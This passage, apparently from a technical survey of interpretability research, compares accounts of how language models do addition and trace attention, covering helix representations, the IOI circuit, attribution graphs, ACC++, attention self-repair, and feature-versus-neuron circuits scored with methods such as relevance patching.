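| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the 10-position dial, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The 100-position dial would be enough by itself if the model could read it exactly. If the model can only read that dial roughly, the smaller dials help settle the last digit.

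Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number. At the best layer, inserting the activation from the clean prompt raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the fit's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing only the helix hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

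In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two helices to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This matches the broad layout that Nikankin and colleagues found, in which attention moves the numbers and later MLPs calculate. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The helix for the sum was also less important in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. The evidence that models represent numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add them with the Clock algorithm.

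### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a similar graph in their 18-layer research model. The graph has several parallel paths, which differ in how precisely they represent the numbers:

- The final-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "sum ends in 5".
- Less precise paths use the rough size of each number to estimate that the sum is near 92.

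The results combine to promote 95. What the researchers call lookup-table features sit between the input features and the sum features. One of these is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, like an entry in an addition table.

The researchers explain why a network might need this intermediate step. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is u(a) + v(b), a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

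[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature of this kind therefore can't detect a sum in one step.

The same limit applies to ordinary neurons, but not to the gated neurons in Llama models, which multiply two such sums together. The argument shows that a step is missing, but not that this step has to be a lookup table.

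To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing either number's final-digit features weakened the whole final-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size estimate but left the final-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the model uses separate paths for the final digit and the rough size.

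When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. In both cases the tens digit stayed at 9, as expected if separate paths compute the two digits, but the graph didn't predict which final digit would replace the 5. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

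| Study | Models | Account of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Many neurons that follow simple rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Rotation of numbers on a helix |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 18-layer research model | Parallel paths with lookup-table features |

The neuron and helix accounts can therefore be checked against each other on the same models, though their prompts and tests differ. The attribution graph was built on a model that neither of them studied. It most resembles the neuron account's bag of heuristics, as Ameisen and colleagues note, because both have separate units for rough size and for remainders.

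### Do transcoders break up the helix?

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the graph contains no helix because transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. A transcoder's training objective doesn't reward it for preserving how the numbers are arranged. If the final digits lie on a circle, the transcoder can assign a separate feature to each one. The features carry the same information, but a researcher who looks at them one by one won't see that 6 is next to 7, or that 9 is next to 0.

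Claude 3.5 Haiku shows evidence of this on another task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the model represents character counts along curved surfaces, which families of sparse features divide into discrete pieces.

But transcoders can't be the only reason for the discrete rules, because Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in ordinary neurons. A threshold can also turn a smooth input into a discrete rule. Take an invented unit that reads the 10-position dial for each number:

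output = ReLU(cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) − 1.9)

For 36 + 59, both cosines equal 1, so the output is 0.1. If either final digit is off by one, its cosine falls to 0.81, the total drops below zero and the unit switches off. The unit is therefore active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. A researcher could correctly describe it as reading two circles, based on its input, or as an entry in a lookup table, based on a plot of its output.

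Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J. They selected the most important 1% of neurons and fitted each one's pre-activation with a straight line plus waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. With all other neurons ablated, running the model on the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real values. So in these models, many of the neurons that look like heuristics may take their input from the helix.

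Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the algorithmic and heuristic accounts within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 help to compute such sums across several tasks. They fall into separate clusters, each handling a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A group of neurons can thus carry out a calculation on circles that would be hard to recognise from any single neuron. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also tries to connect these accounts, by following multi-digit addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B.

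These findings support the view that the accounts describe one computation at different levels, but some results don't fit. The wave fits leave about a quarter of GPT-J's performance unexplained. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, which these waves can't describe. They also suspect that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are side effects of how the model represents numbers. On the greater-than task, ablating the ordered arrangement of years in GPT-2 small had little effect, so a transcoder that lost this arrangement might still capture most of the mechanism.

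It is also unclear how many transcoder features correspond to anything specific in the original MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, around half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. For those features, the neuron and transcoder accounts may describe the same unit. The other features varied more between training runs and matched less closely how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

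Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test arithmetic, so their results don't show which kind the lookup-table features are. To find out, one could train several transcoders on a model with a known helix, such as GPT-J, and rotate the 10-position dial from 6 to 7. If the lookup features read from the helix, the "6 + 9" feature should switch off and the "7 + 9" feature should switch on in every transcoder that has learned them.

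## What happens when attention does the work?

Suppose an attention head reads from two earlier tokens. The first has a value of 4 and the second a value of 0. The head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so it outputs 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. The weights depend partly on each token's key. If a change to the first token's key swaps the weights, the output falls to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.

Patching the key therefore shows an effect of 2. An attribution graph holds the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25, so it gives the key an effect of 0 and the first value an effect of 3. The graph accounts for the whole output but doesn't explain why the head attends more to the first token. This omission is serious if the model answers a question by using attention to select which token to copy, but does little harm if the computation being studied happens elsewhere.

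### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separate calculations. To decide where to look, it computes a score for each pair of a reading token d and an earlier token s:

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s)

Here x(d) and x(s) are the tokens' residual stream vectors. The reading token supplies the query, the other token supplies the key, and the matrix W_QK determines which queries match which keys. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights add up to 1. (Models also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax.) In the example, scores of 1.1 and 0 would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1.

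The second calculation determines what the head copies:

output(d) = Σ weight(d, s) × W_OV x(s), summed over the tokens s

Researchers call the two parts of an attention head QK (query and key) and OV (output and value). Patching lets an upstream change affect both. A standard attribution graph traces effects through OV and treats the result of QK as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues made this choice when they first traced transcoder features through attention heads. They acknowledged that it hid how features affect where later heads attend, but found OV alone very informative.

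### The circuit for indirect objects

Attention does most of the known work in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. To continue the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the model can find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do | Where their output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it | Keys of the induction heads |
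| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and send a similar signal | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | The model's output |
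| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | The model's output |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are knocked out | The model's output |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the correct name's logit and gave that name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, they passed names through the heads' OV matrices. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

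To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", the researchers applied path patching to the name movers' queries and identified four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

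A standard attribution graph could show the last step of this mechanism as an edge from the token "Mary" to the output "Mary". If the graph's target were the logit difference, it could also show a competing edge from "John", but it couldn't show why one edge was larger. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. When the attention weights are frozen, the S-inhibition heads lose their main route to the output, and so do the three classes of heads that feed into them. The negative name movers would also be hard to see, because each edge sums the effects of all the heads that carry it.

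These conclusions follow from how the two methods work, not from a direct comparison, since Wang and colleagues did not draw an attribution graph. They also couldn't explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, and they left the MLPs unexplained, even though the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Transcoder features might help explain the MLPs.

The attention mechanism did yield a testable prediction. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well in an added sentence should cause errors. With this addition, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the errors.

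### "Aunt Sally" and multiple choice

Ameisen and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in their own graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which the model correctly completed with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but these show only that the model produced "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier. They don't show the induction step, in which the model finds whatever followed the previous "Aunt". Researchers had already explained induction heads in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their result could count as a step backwards.

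In the other failure, the missing step is harder to guess. The model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced its answer, "B", to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features mattered.

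Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" on many prompts where attention patterns are central to the model's behaviour. They say they focused their case studies on behaviour where attention patterns were less important, so their published successes don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

### Explaining a score with pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues returned to both prompts, using the same model, and added explanations of attention to the graphs. Their method relies on the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from the reading token and one from the token it attends to. A pair contributes

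a(i) × a(j) × f(i)ᵀ W_QK f(j)

where a(i) and a(j) are the features' activations and f(i) and f(j) are their directions in the residual stream. The table uses invented numbers to show how the pairs might explain the score of 1.1 from the earlier example.

| Reading token, "Aunt" | Earlier token, "Sally" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | +0.8 |
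| Constant (bias) term | "Name" | +0.5 |
| All other pairs and errors | | −0.2 |

The number of pairs can be large. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 for a single score.

Explaining an edge also requires knowing which heads carried it. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one of them or skip them all, so there are 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided tracing these routes by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, which let them divide each edge among the heads of one layer. However, effects through the MLPs are not linear in this graph, whereas they are in a transcoder graph, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

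On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, so some heads seem to compensate when others stop attending to the name.

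In the multiple-choice question, certain heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. They generally tended to do this, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Moving these features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers could only partly trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

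In a third case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Many of the features that the two sets of heads read from "banana" are similar, so a graph that doesn't separate the heads misses the main difference. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries shifted attention to "banana" from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No".

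The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers had used edge attribution patching to find consistency-checking heads in open models. The two families of methods thus support a similar account of how models check answers, although they were applied to different models.

Explaining a token's attention score doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to "Sally" because the other tokens have low scores. The method calculates those scores too, but a researcher has to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

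### Replacing or simplifying attention

Another option is to train a readable substitute for attention, just as transcoders substitute for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe trying to imitate an attention layer with many simple heads. Some heads were interpretable, but training problems stalled the project. The team then trained multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information between tokens, on an 18-layer model. These features reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they help show what information attention moves, but not why.

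In these experiments, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy when each feature could use only a single head. This suggests the model spreads some of its attention behaviour over several heads, which is a difficulty for any method that studies heads one at a time.

Other researchers have built replacements that do explain attention patterns. *Low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa) replaces each attention layer with a larger number of simpler heads, only a few of which are active on each token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined it with transcoders to trace induction through a two-layer model too small to show much else. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since applied the combination to Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the resulting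 graphs available. Each attention node in these graphs comes with the feature pairs that best explain where it attends.

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, and then drew attribution graphs with CLTs. These graphs needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. They are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

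### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain attention without a substitute model or a second prompt. Their method, ACC++, refines one from Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. To explain why a head attends to a certain token, ACC++ proceeds as follows:

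1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all the earlier components.
2. Measure how much each component writes along each of the head's directions. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate each signal's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG.
4. Remove the signals with the largest effects, one by one, until the weight falls below a threshold.

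The removed signals become edges in the circuit. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer and repeats these steps for every head it reaches. Removing a signal is a form of ablation, but it only requires recalculating one head's attention weights, so ACC++ needs just one forward pass of the model.

The table shows the average circuit size for single IOI prompts. The last column gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. This test is lenient, because a vague description can pass it.

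| Model | Nodes | Edges | Edges with the earlier method | Signals with a passing description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 639 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 354 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 7,086 | 31% |

Franco and colleagues compared their circuits with reference circuits for the same tasks and found that they matched about as well as the earlier method's circuits had. They also show the scores that Franco and Crovella reported for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups depending on which of the two names came first in the prompt, a difference that a single circuit for the whole task would hide.

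In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal causes one of Wang and colleagues' name movers to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first in the pair, that signal doesn't apply, and the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals it receives in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

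Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that ACDC circuits with different edges were often interchangeable in a copying task. The opposing signals at a single head are stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in edges would be. A further test would be to swap the signals between the two kinds of sentence and see whether the name mover still selects the right name.

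ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. This is almost the opposite of the limitation of a standard attribution graph, which traces computation through MLPs but does not explain why attention heads attend where they do.

### Attention self-repair

Patching can measure the effect of a key or query, but it can also badly underestimate it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. The tokens have values 1, 1 and 0 and attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating the first token's score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating only the second score moves its weight to the first token, and the output again stays at 1. The output changes only if you ablate both scores.

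Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It resembles the backup heads in the IOI circuit, but the compensation happens within a single head, because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1.

Gradient methods such as EAP have the same problem. The gradient of the output with respect to the score of token j is

s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k)), summed over all other tokens k

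where s is a token's attention weight and g is the effect of one unit of that weight on the output. In the example from the start of this section, the gradient for the first score is 0.75 × 0.25 × (4 − 0) = 0.75. Swapping the weights means lowering that score by 2.2, from 1.1 to −1.1, so the estimated effect is 1.65. That is fairly close to the true effect of 2. But in the three-token example, the first two tokens have the same g, and the third has a weight of 0. Every term is then zero, so EAP would find no effect for either of the two scores that produce the output.

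To correct this, Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes how EAP calculates its gradients. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it divides the attention scores by 2 before applying softmax. This evens out the weights, so 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. With the same values of 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.031 for the first score instead of 0.005. The gradient no longer nearly vanishes because the third token, whose value is different, gets more weight.

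GIM also treats the normalisation denominators as constants, as an attribution graph does, and corrects for double counting when one signal feeds both the query and the key. Suppose a signal of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query of 12 and by 5 to give a key of 15. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, so removing the signal lowers it by 180. A gradient estimate adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key and gets 360. GIM halves this estimate, but that is only a rough correction for a component that feeds mainly the query or mainly the key.

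Self-repair appears to be common. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on their cut-offs for what qualifies. More direct evidence is that ablating the two largest attention scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

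But the softmax correction for self-repair may not be the main reason GIM works well. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and tested how well the method identified important input tokens. For Llama-3.2 3B on a set of yes-or-no questions, one measure of accuracy stayed at 0.72 without the softmax correction, but fell to 0.49 without the fixed denominators and to 0.47 without the halving. On some other models and datasets, removing the softmax correction did more harm.

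Estimating the joint effect isn't always right either. GIM assumes that a change earlier in the model will affect all the interacting scores together. If the change affects only one of them, the other token does compensate, and the small effect that ordinary patching measures is correct.

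## Does the difference lie in the units or in the scoring?

Attribution graphs differ from most patching circuits in two ways. Their nodes are learned features instead of the model's own heads and neurons, and their scores come from linear attribution instead of patching. If a graph is easier to read than a patching circuit, or less faithful, either difference could be the reason. But the two choices can be made independently. Marks and colleagues apply patching estimates to features, and Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) train masks over features in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. Every combination in the table below has at least one example.

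| Units | Patching and its estimates | Learned masks | Linear attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | ACDC, EAP | Edge Pruning | Information flow routes |
| Neurons | Nikankin and colleagues | Subnetwork probing | Arora and colleagues |
| Learned features | Marks and colleagues | Caples and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |

### Patching estimates for features

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder rewrites a vector x as

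x = Σ f(i) × v(i) + b + ε

where f(i) is the activation of feature i, v(i) is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Because ε makes the sum exact, the rewriting doesn't change the model's output. Each f(i) and each ε then becomes a node that researchers can patch like any other. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of each patch with averaged gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and scored the edges in a similar way. Nothing in this scoring is specific to features.

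Running the same procedure on neurons allows a direct comparison of units with the same model, agreement tasks and metric. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, but it took ablating hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

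The comparison slightly favors features because an error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than a single neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' performance, though removing those for MLPs and attention did less harm.

A larger problem is that they define a neuron, in a footnote, as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. For an MLP layer, their "neurons" were the entries of the layer's output, not its hidden units.

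Readable units also allow some uses that a list of attention heads doesn't. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A human then read the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The best-case version of this method with neurons instead of features reached only 75.5% on profession.

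### Masks over features

Caples and colleagues point out that placing three autoencoders in every layer of an 80-layer model would require 240 of them. They instead used four, about ten layers apart, in the residual stream of Gemma 9B. Later layers get all their information through this stream, so a few well-spaced autoencoders can show what information reaches them. They then trained an on/off mask for every feature at every token to match the full model's logit difference.

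In one comparison, masks and integrated gradients were applied to the same features, so only the scoring differed. Masks gave more faithful circuits at a given size on every task tested. The gap was widest when the model had to predict the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the performance. The two methods were closer on subject-verb agreement. One mask circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Masks had a built-in advantage because they were trained on the same logit difference that the test measured. Integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on completeness.

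Caples and colleagues left out error nodes because including them can make bad autoencoders score better. The worse an autoencoder is, the more information ends up in its error node. That node counts as one unit, so a bad autoencoder can produce a smaller circuit with the same faithfulness.

Their dictionary circuit also led to a prediction about the full model. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words but don't distinguish between a dictionary's keys and its values. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value, then prompted the model to look up "Ethan" as a key. Python would return an error. Gemma gave a 66% probability to "1", the start of a number, and only 8% to the start of an error message. This was a single prompt, but Gemma made the mistake the circuit implied.

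Because it uses so few autoencoders, the circuit doesn't show how or where the model computed anything. On IOI, a name needs a feature at each of the four layers just to reach the output, even if nothing in between changes it. An attribution graph represents that path with edges.

### Which numbers count as neurons?

Arora and colleagues varied both the units and the scoring in one experiment. They applied the agreement tasks and much of the code from Marks and colleagues to Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four tasks, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the top k, replaced all other nodes of the same kind with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders that have eight times as many features as the dimension of the vectors they decompose. Error terms could enter a circuit if they scored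 highly enough.

The experiment separated two things that earlier work had called neurons. An MLP layer first computes its hidden activations, h, and then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output:

m = W_down × h

Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 5 and output weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. It adds 3, −2 and 1 to the first three entries of m. Keeping its contribution takes one node if the nodes are entries of h, but three if they are entries of m. In a real model, the contribution spreads over thousands of entries of m.

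The layer's nonlinearity also acts on each entry of h separately, so training can give each entry its own role. This is a reason to expect individual entries of h to be meaningful, and no comparable reason applies to individual entries of m.

When scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which closed most of the gap with features. This difference probably also explains much of the earlier advantage of features in Pythia-70M, although the factor of 100 may not hold for such a small model.

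### Relevance patching

The rest of the gap came from the scoring. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which they had developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. The formula looks just like attribution patching:

score(n) = (z′(n) − z(n)) · ρ(n)

As before, z(n) and z′(n) are a node's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. The only change is that ρ(n) replaces the gradient with that of a simplified model, in which some quantities are fixed at their clean-prompt values. The rules for this simplification come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs so that the shares sum to the output.

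| Operation | RelP | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Fixes the denominator | Does the same |
| Attention | Fixes the attention weights | Does the same |
| Activation function | Fixes the factor that scales the input | Uses transcoder features instead |
| Product of two signals in an MLP | Gives each signal half the credit | Uses transcoder features instead |

Llama's MLPs use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28, the factor is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates that x has no effect. RelP's third rule holds the factor fixed at 0.22, so it attributes the whole output, −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, to x.

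Llama's neurons then multiply that result by a second signal. RelP halves the credit for each signal, which avoids the same double counting that GIM corrects for queries and keys.

Outside the MLPs, RelP works on nearly the same frozen model as circuit tracing. It can also run without a second prompt, and its score is then z(n) · ρ(n), which compares each node with zero. In the Merkel example, where h = ReLU(s + c − 2), RelP with a corrupted prompt gives c an effect of 4 and s an effect of 0, just as EAP does. Without the corrupted prompt, it gives c an effect of 3 and s an effect of 2, which are the attribution edges. Part of the apparent difference between patching and attribution graphs is therefore a difference in the baseline, which researchers can change without changing the units or the rest of the scoring.

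Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP matched the activation patching results more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

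Because RelP fixes the attention weights, it also misses effects that work by changing those weights, as an attribution graph does. On IOI, it should therefore miss much of what the S-inhibition heads do. A correlation over many nodes can be high even when the errors on a few of them are large.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks with about 200 neurons, as sparse as the circuits made of features. RelP needed one backward pass, against ten for their version of integrated gradients. (It also did better than the other attribution methods on a public benchmark for circuit discovery.)

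The change in scoring helped neurons more than features. RelP slightly improved circuits built from features of MLP outputs but did not improve those built from features of the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues similarly found that RelP's feature circuits in Pythia-70M were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. This may be because features suffer less from noisy gradients. Comparing units under a single scoring method can therefore be misleading, because the method may suit one kind of unit better.

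The result also held when the researchers scored nodes against a baseline of zero instead of using corrupted prompts. Hidden activations still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP needed fewer hidden activations than integrated gradients did.

Finding a small set of edges was harder. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the connections between them. The best ranking counted only direct effects and blocked the routes through other MLP layers, which is also how an attribution graph defines an edge. It passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, so an explanation with relatively few nodes can still have too many edges for anyone to read.

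This is the most direct evidence on whether features are necessary for a small circuit, but it covers features from autoencoders, not transcoders, and agreement is a simple behaviour. The researchers report that further results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

### From Dallas to Austin with neurons

Arora and colleagues then revisited the best-known example of circuit tracing, in which Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wrote 50 similar questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used RelP to trace each one from the sum of the model's five highest logits, without a corrupted prompt. The graph included neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that the researchers excluded by hand.

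For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers already had automatic descriptions of the model's neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful ones. These fell into six groups that matched the categories in the transcoder graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the descriptions match their group names only loosely. For example, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

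| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units | Cross-layer transcoder features | MLP neurons |
| Extra network to train | Yes | No |
| Test of the Texas step | Swap in California features | Suppress the Texas neurons |
| Answer after the test | Sacramento | Capitals of other states |

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested, but the "state" group did not change it. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on a majority of the questions.

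The interventions are good evidence that the labels roughly describe what these neurons do. The match with the transcoder graph is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew the six categories before they sorted the neurons, and they set aside more than 200 others. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't establish which method gives the more accurate graph. The neuron study does show that researchers can find a readable multi-step circuit of this kind without training a transcoder.

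### Why transcoders beat neurons in an earlier test

Ameisen and colleagues also compared their transcoders with neurons, keeping only the neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold on each token. For the same number of active units, transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs and the model's predictions more accurately.

Both findings can be true, because the two studies chose neurons differently and then asked them to do different things. Suppose a layer has three neurons:

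| Neuron | Activation | Effect per unit on "are" minus "is" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

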